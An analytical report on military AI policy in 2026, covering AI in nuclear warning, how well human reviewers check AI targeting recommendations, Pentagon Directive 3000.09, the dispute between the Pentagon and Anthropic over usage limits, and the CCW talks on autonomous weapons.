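The strictest American text on warning was probably in a framework that the Biden administration issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The framework prohibited using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not mention nuclear weapons, rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework and its ban.

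The new memorandum called for a replacement policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, or by early September. Either could have restored the safeguard, but there is no clear public sign that one did. Section 1638 remains, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The President still has sole authority to order a launch, and Correll still says that AI will not replace people for key decisions. But a written prohibition that also covered the information on which the President relies has probably lapsed.

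The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would restore only part of it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the text categorically bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. In the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the full Congress would accept the draft.

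### What a human launch order leaves open

Suppose satellites report five missiles and the radars have not yet detected any. In one briefing, the President hears that software rates an attack as 95% likely. In another, he hears that one sensor type has reported five missiles, that the radars should detect them within six minutes, and that the software has never processed a real attack. In both cases he makes the decision himself and the Senate's ban is satisfied, but he is much more likely to launch after the first briefing.

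Software can affect that briefing by discarding a signal as noise, merging two tracks, setting how confident the report sounds or putting one response at the top of a list. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they need AI to keep up. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their mental blind spots.

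CNN reported in September that, during the 2026 war with Iran, AI had given the US military false intelligence involving a Chinese ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as a near miss between nuclear powers. It concerned conventional forces and intelligence reports, so it provides little evidence about the reliability of missile-warning software, but it does show that false information from AI can reach the military during a war.

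A ban on all AI in warning systems would be a poor policy, because people and older computers produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and better filters could prevent some future ones. More specific rules could keep most of the benefit. Governments could require separate software for satellites and radars, and a display of what each has detected before any model combines the data. They could also record who may change the threshold for an alarm, and forbid anyone to raise the assumed chance of an attack based on a prediction alone.

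The Nuclear Threat Initiative favours regular independent reviews of whole nuclear systems for the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one such review, which Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2022, before the present push to add AI. A new review could feed false attacks into a copy of the warning system and measure how often the satellite software and the radar software make the same mistake.

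## How well people check a machine's recommendations

Most of the systems described so far depend on a person to reject a wrong label, score or warning. That person's approval is a check only if they have evidence besides the machine's output, enough time to study it, some knowledge of the machine's usual mistakes, and the freedom to refuse. In the example of the missile launcher under the trees, an officer would need to have the drone video as well as the software's label, have a few minutes to watch it, know that the software sometimes confuses launchers with fuel tankers, and have a commander who will accept a refusal.

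An officer may have to answer for a strike that they had no real means of stopping. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in high-risk work, calls this an "illusion of human control". It judges oversight by how much it reduces harm, and a signature on a target file is very little evidence that it does.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

The number of mistakes that get past a reviewer depends on three things:

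wrong approvals = proposals × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch half of the errors approve 50 wrong targets. Reviewers who catch 5% approve 95, almost as many as if nobody had checked.

Better software makes fewer wrong proposals, but it may also make reviewers less careful, because they rarely find a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The better software can still be worth having. If 5% of its proposals were wrong, reviewers who caught nothing would approve 50 wrong proposals in every 1,000.

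Reviewers also catch fewer errors when they see the same data as the machine. Suppose that, of the 100 wrong proposals, 60 come from outdated records that the reviewers also read, and 40 come from images that the software misread. Reviewers who spot half of the misread images and none of the outdated records catch 20 errors and approve 80 wrong targets. With more time on the same files, they could catch at most 40. The file on the school in Minab contained such an outdated record. A label can also affect what people see, since someone who opens an image already marked "launcher" will tend to look for the features of a launcher.

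The formula leaves out the correct proposals that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejects every proposal catches every error but also lets every real launcher escape. To judge reviewers fairly, one has to know how many wrong proposals and how many correct proposals they reject.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led them to reject it. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable.

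Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser *Vincennes* as an example of aversion. The example is doubtful, because the crew, under stress, may have misread correct data from the ship's computers without ever distrusting it.

### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and ten real ones. After most of their answers, an adviser gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

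In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people with more knowledge understand its limits. That is plausible, but these rates include both changes that corrected an answer and changes that made it wrong, so a low rate could also come from people ignoring good advice.

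In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
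| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. This could be partly because they were much better at the task. The public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

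The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for background in AI, which had no significant effect. It is therefore hard to attribute the gap to West Point's teaching about AI in particular. General military training could explain it, and so could the kind of person who applies to West Point. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

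Kahn and colleagues' measure of aversion, in the last row of the table, is probably far too high. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a figure of 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

None of these figures measures how often people catch a machine's errors in real targeting. The participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the software's label first. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat that the machine does not flag.

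### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting tool

A larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found too little trust in the machine. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

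*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

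This result and Israeli officers' accounts of approving names in 20 seconds could both be accurate, though they are hard to reconcile. The experiments measured how individuals respond to a machine, whereas commanders may have set the 20-second check as a procedure. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that if standing orders require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and staff free of automation bias would still approve bad targets.

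Reviewers who are more suspicious of a machine are not necessarily better at finding its mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes were wrong, reviewers who refused 20% of the proposals at random would stop about 20 wrong strikes and 180 right ones. Comparing approval rates for human and machine advice therefore cannot show whether participants refused the strikes they should have.

Senior American officers also expressed conditional trust in military AI in an October 2023 survey reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated fictional AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control. The survey produced nearly 100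 usable responses, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, and the sample does not represent the US military as a whole. The officers' preferences are sensible, but a survey of attitudes cannot show how carefully they would check a target when tired.

People may resist a machine's moral advice more than its factual claims. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another considered the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. If officers in general think this way, they might dispute software's advice on whether a strike is worth ten civilian lives but accept its identification of the target as a militant.

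### When the evidence is hard to read

Other experiments have found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation that left them unsure of the answer. When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identifications, even though the robot disagreed at random. Making the robot more human-like increased their trust only modestly.

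These results may differ from the cadets' because the cadets could more easily check the answer for themselves. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft, while Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left their participants uncertain.

An Australian experiment partly fits this explanation. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which officer trainees watched 12 short films and decided whether to shoot the person in each, who turned out to be carrying a weapon or a harmless object. Some films had a correct label of the kind that recognition software produces, some had a wrong one and some had none. The labels made no difference to the first 54 trainees, so the researchers blurred and darkened the films for another 27.

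| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear films, 54 trainees | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred films, 27 trainees | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The result for the clear films is consistent with people ignoring labels when they can see for themselves. Labels should have mattered more for the blurred films, but the 27 trainees made only 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

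The trainees' own judgement was not very reliable either. In the clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the object was a rifle, but 32% when it was an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. Most trainees were confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong, so a commander can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

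Evidence on time pressure comes mainly from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested 28 people who examined tissue images with AI advice. Under time pressure, their average score for reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where a higher score means they gave the advice more weight. The rise is modest, and the test had none of the danger or noise of a command post. Still, it suggests that hurried reviewers use the machine to replace some of their own work, while also having less time to notice its mistakes.

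### Training, uncertainty and explanations

The cadets' results are encouraging about military education in general, but they do not show which lessons helped. Short courses call for caution, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch. Training on a particular system's errors seems more promising than general lessons about AI. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE recommends simulations in which commanders learn to evaluate a system's behaviour and recognise anomalies. It also argues that the Israeli military's procedures already promote critical use. An army could test such training by measuring the share of the system's errors that officers catch before and after it.

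Telling reviewers how reliable the software is may also help, if the information is true. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a "tested" adviser as for one still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good judgement, but the labels were uninformative. Correctness was random in the experiment, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer could make the same mistake by relying on a manufacturer's accuracy figure from clear weather when the target is under cloud.

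Explanations can help people check a machine's recommendation, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation can do more harm than no explanation. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap in approval between human and machine advice, which is an improvement only if the extra approvals were correct. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, notes that explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong advice in some studies and increased it in others.

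One alternative is to supply evidence and hold back the recommendation. The same paper describes a nutrition experiment in which people engaged more deeply with AI explanations alone than with explanations and recommendations together. In targeting, the analyst could see the image, its date and its source, and name the object before seeing the software's label. This would take a few seconds and produce a judgement uninfluenced by the label.

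### Second reviewers, planted errors, logs and limits on tempo

Armed forces do not appear to have published trials of these four remedies, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

A second reviewer adds much more when they have different evidence from the first. In the earlier example, the first reviewer left 80 wrong targets, 60 from outdated records and 20 from misread images. A second reviewer who works independently from the same files and spots half of the misread images reduces the total to 70. One who has new satellite photographs and catches half of all the remaining errors reduces it to 40. The second reviewer should not know that a colleague has already approved the target, because they may then simply defer to that colleague.

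A commander could measure the catch rate directly by having staff plant proposals they know to be wrong in the queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airport security similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Small tests give only a rough answer. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With 100 caught out of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. Somebody could also strike a planted target by mistake. Training data in a live warning system caused the nuclear alert of 1979, so the software would have to block any strike order against a planted target, and exercises would be a safer place to begin.

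Logs can reveal weak reviewing even without planted errors. If tests show that 10% of a system's proposals are wrong, and reviewers refuse only 10 out of 1,000, they have caught at most 10 of the 100 errors. A log can also record how long a reviewer had the file open and whether they looked at the original image, but it won't stop a strike in progress. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who correct single outputs as they appear and those who watch for patterns over days or weeks. Logs mainly help the second group, and are useful only if somebody has the authority to suspend the system when the refusal rate looks suspicious.

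Limits on tempo would protect the time that the other checks require. Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes and ten reviewers work 12-hour shifts. They can review 480 targets in a shift. If the software proposes 1,000, the commander can let 520 wait, find more reviewers, or cut each review to about seven minutes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The hours saved on searching are a clear benefit if staff use some of them for review.

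Shereshevsky argues that even a perfect reviewer would approve far more destruction if software multiplied the supply of lawful targets. The laws of war do not require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that an army in a bitter urban war might seek widespread destruction without such software.

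A fixed limit would be dangerous when a launcher is about to fire. It makes more sense for buildings and other targets that will still be there tomorrow, because an extra hour of review usually does little harm.

### The comparison with people working unaided

Supporters of these tools can fairly argue that people also make serious mistakes without them. In the Australian experiment, trainees with no labels made the wrong decision in 22% of the clear films and 33% of the blurred ones. RUSI attributes the Minab strike to people not taking enough care to keep target intelligence current. If tired analysts miss more than software does, refusing to use the software could lead to more civilian deaths.

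The reply is right that software should be compared with real people rather than perfect ones, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose that staff working alone propose 50 targets, of which 20% are wrong, and staff with software propose 1,000, of which 10% are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors in both cases and approve all the correct targets, they approve 5 wrong targets from the staff working alone and 50 from the staff with software.

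| | Staff alone | Staff with software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong approvals | 5 | 50 |
| Right approvals | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 11% | 5% |

The software halves the risk that any one approved target is wrong, but the number of wrong strikes rises tenfold. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the other 900 strikes achieve and how many people they kill.

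A randomised trial could settle much of the factual dispute. Researchers would take several hundred past cases in which later investigation established the truth, and give them to staff working alone, to software alone, and to staff using the software. Both groups of staff would have the same evidence and time. The researchers would count the targets wrongly approved and wrongly rejected, then repeat the trial at the pace of a real campaign, with the software producing as many proposals as it can.

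Finding out whether the reviewers add anything would require testing the software alone as well. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, which can happen when people overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Some of the test cases should also contain outdated records that mislead everyone, because reviewers tested only on misread images would look more reliable than they are.

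## What national and international rules require

None of the main rules on military AI requires an army to run such a trial or sets a minimum share of errors that its reviewers must catch. Most of them are internal policies or political promises. The most detailed is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, an internal Pentagon policy that the department can change.

### Directive 3000.09

The Directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the broader decision to use a weapon, so it does not require human approval of each shot. The Directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, even those that target people, and relies instead on testing and review by senior officials.

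The Department of Defense requires realistic trials of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after software changes. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. A munition authorised to search for launchers in one valley until dusk must therefore stop searching at dusk. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

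The Directive tells developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no maximum error rate. It adds that reducing the risk does not mean avoiding it entirely by never engaging targets.

Autonomous weapons normally also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

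Four groups of weapons are exempt, as these examples show.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a launcher an operator marked | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while its crew watches | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
| Similar gun protecting an uncrewed vessel on deployment | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against objects |
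| Device that disables drones' electronics by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Gun that picks out and shoots people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Munition that searches a valley for launchers | Yes | It selects its own targets in an attack |
| Software that lists launchers for an officer to approve | Outside the Directive | Not a weapon |

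A drone that can either choose targets itself or leave the choice to its crew needs the review even if the crew always chooses. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Commanders need the same approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it outside its exemption. In principle, this stops a unit from turning a defensive gun into an offensive one by changing its standing orders.

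The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements or the standard of human judgement. Commanders will most want new weapons quickly during a war, so the review may be easiest to skip when a mistake is most likely.

The Directive does not require the department to publish the result of a review. Congress partly addressed this in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which requires yearly reports to the congressional defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

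### Software that only recommends

Maven and similar systems fall outside the Directive because they are not weapons, but the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to them. Under these principles, staff must remain responsible for the AI they use, and its methods and data must be open to audit. No panel of senior officials has to confirm that a targeting program meets the principles before staff use it.

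CSIS proposes extending the rules to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The argument for this is that the rules' current scope does not depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A munition that can destroy one truck needs two rounds of approval, while a program that ranks a thousand targets in a day needs none. A person who hurriedly checks the program's recommendations using the same data will catch few mistakes, although such checks are the usual argument against the change.

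CSIS's proposal is very broad, however, because even a weather forecast or a translation can lead to a kill. Developers may update targeting software every few weeks, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not study each version. A slow review could also result in deaths if it delayed useful corrections, such as those Palantir made to Maven after the Minab strike.

A narrower rule would answer most of these objections. The Pentagon could apply the Directive's testing and interface requirements to software that nominates, ranks or identifies targets, and require senior review only if the software starts proposing a new class of target. Developers would then have to measure how often the software and its reviewers are both wrong about a target, which matters more than who signs the approval.

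### The 2026 changes in Washington

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy for adopting AI faster. It required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Under such a contract, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law permits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so the wording covers them too, subject to the Directive. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists the strategy among the setbacks for international limits.

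President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, set a 90-day deadline for updating the Directive and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently still with no public text. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the Directive, so they should know if a revision exists, but they need not publish the notice.

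According to the memorandum, the White House wants the updated Directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum makes commanders at every level accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it does not repeat the Directive's phrase about human judgement. A new Directive could keep that phrase, which the memorandum does not forbid, or replace it with a duty to obey the chain of command. A munition attacking anything in a valley on a general's orders would meet that duty.

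But the memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a munition in flight if it searches for targets without a radio link. A strict reading would therefore rule out the weapons that jamming has made most attractive. Officials will probably avoid that result by applying the test to a whole fleet over months rather than to one munition in the air, because the same memorandum calls for faster adoption.

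Just Security argued in July that the Directive's definitions need updating rather than overhauling. That seems right for the scattered tanks, where a sentence on how long a group of targets counts as a "specific target group" would help. Rewriting the three categories would make it harder to compare new weapons with those that officials have already reviewed.

Congress could put some of these rules into law through the defence act for fiscal 2027. Liang reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, including the ban on AI launch decisions described earlier. The House writes its own bill, and both chambers must agree on one version before the President can sign it.

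### May a supplier limit military use?

The "any lawful use" order led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree to drop both limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

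The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits, not a company. Officials did not want to need a supplier's permission during an operation. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander who has built a plan around a tool needs to know that it will work.

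The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who could change the rule later, rather than what the Pentagon intended to do in 2026. Officials said existing law and policy were sufficient protection, but the main protection on autonomous weapons is the Directive, which the Pentagon can revise by itself and which the President ordered it to revise three months later. A limit in a contract would remain in force under a new Directive, at least until the contract ended.

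OpenAI accepted the "lawful" standard and reached its own agreement within hours of the deadline. Its published terms barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the Directive does not require a person to approve each target, that restriction may exclude very little. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards, which could be a stronger limit than the wording of the terms.

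When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that American law provides mainly for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. The label threatened the company's business with other defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but found that the government had probably gone further and punished the company for its public criticism.

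In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute while it heard a challenge to it. The court gave more weight to the government's need to manage its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether a supplier may attach such limits.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two of the President's assistants. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National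 Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider the termination clause a response to the Anthropic case.

The memorandum combines two different powers. One is to switch off or alter a system during a war, which would worry any armed force, including a foreign one that buys American software. The other is to set limits on use that both parties accept before they sign. Those limits do not surprise a commander, and a government that dislikes them can buy from someone else. A model trained to refuse to pick human targets falls somewhere in between. Its refusal is "preventing use", but the buyer can discover it by testing the model.

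Supplier limits are a weak safeguard. A company can abandon its limits under commercial pressure, and a rival can supply what it withholds. Supplier limits mattered in 2026 because no statute set equivalent ones.

### What other armed forces promise

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, it lets the amount of involvement vary. The British government has also said it does not possess fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That promise sounds stricter than the American position, but what it rules out depends on the meaning of "fully". If a commander's decision to launch counts as involvement, a munition that then searches a valley by itself might not be "fully" autonomous.

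NATO adopted six principles in 2021, under which members should use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and ensure clear human responsibility. The principles cover all military AI, including targeting software that the American Directive leaves out. But they are broad, and each member applies them through its own rules. They do not specify who in an allied headquarters must check a target that Maven proposes.

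Israel has argued at the United Nations that existing law is adequate and that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's development and use, as well as at the moment of attack. In 2024 the IDF described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The IDF's stated duty to verify each target independently is more specific than the British or NATO wording, though the officers' accounts suggest that the army did not always enforce it.

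Russia's UN papers define a lethal autonomous weapon as an "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. Because ordnance means munitions, a loitering munition such as the V2U could fall outside the definition even if it picks its own targets. The definition would still cover a reusable robot that fires a gun without an operator. Russia accepts that people should keep control over weapons but wants each state to decide how.

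China supports a ban on only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its papers describe an "unacceptable" weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, indiscriminate, able to learn and expand its abilities by itself, and impossible to stop once it has started ("impossibility for termination"). An army would have little use for a weapon with all five features, and a manufacturer could take almost any design out of the class by adding an off switch. China can therefore back the ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

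### The law of armed conflict

All these governments say their weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict. The main modern treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but they accept many of its rules as binding custom.

The Protocol requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Parties must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. These rules do not require a person to approve each target, nor do they excuse a commander because software proposed the target.

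What is "feasible" can change with technology. A staff with plenty of notice and a program that can compare old and new satellite photographs in seconds would find it hard to argue that checking a building was not feasible. AI can therefore raise the legal standard for planned strikes, although no court has yet ruled on such a case.

The Protocol is harder to apply to munitions that search for targets, because it does not settle what counts as one attack. It was written for people who fire weapons at targets they have identified. Suppose a commander sends 20 munitions into the valley for two hours. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm to civilians once, before launch. If each dive is a separate attack, somebody should assess each one separately, which is impossible if the munition has no radio link. Treating the operation as one attack is reasonable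 for a small valley and a short time limit, because the commander can still foresee what the munitions will meet, but over a whole province and a whole night the commander could only guess.

The duty to suspend an attack leads to a similar dispute. A commander who cannot contact a munition will never learn that a bus has pulled up beside the launcher it is targeting. One view is that the duty applies only to what people discover. Another is that an army should not use a weapon it cannot stop when one with a communications link is available. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or two on a place that a person chose.

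### Political promises and the UN talks

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, an attempt to build agreement outside treaties. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it expressly covers decision-support systems. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. It is not legally binding and sets up no inspections. American interest in such texts has since faded. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not.

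Most other governments want binding rules. They have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its expert group's instructions were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), wording that avoided any commitment to a treaty.

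The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the most developed proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict, and would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal, as could a munition that hunts launchers within tight limits, but quadcopters set to destroy everything they meet would be illegal. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. This is a good reason to limit area and time. But the proposal concerns weapons that select targets, so it would not cover a system like Lavender, whose output goes to an officer.

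In August 2026 the ICRC was fairly hopeful, writing in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the expert group's draft report reflected real areas of agreement. The same month, it joined the UN secretary-general in calling the November review conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The group adopted its report by consensus in early September, its chair later told delegates, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that states had by then "significantly watered down" the text, though a record number supported negotiations.

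Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold favours a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which covers the closing days, records the successive drafts in detail.

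| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

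Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Under the final text, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

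The dispute over the verb probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 a Russian-sponsored General Assembly resolution set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Losing the word "protocol" and the mention of prohibitions mattered more. Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

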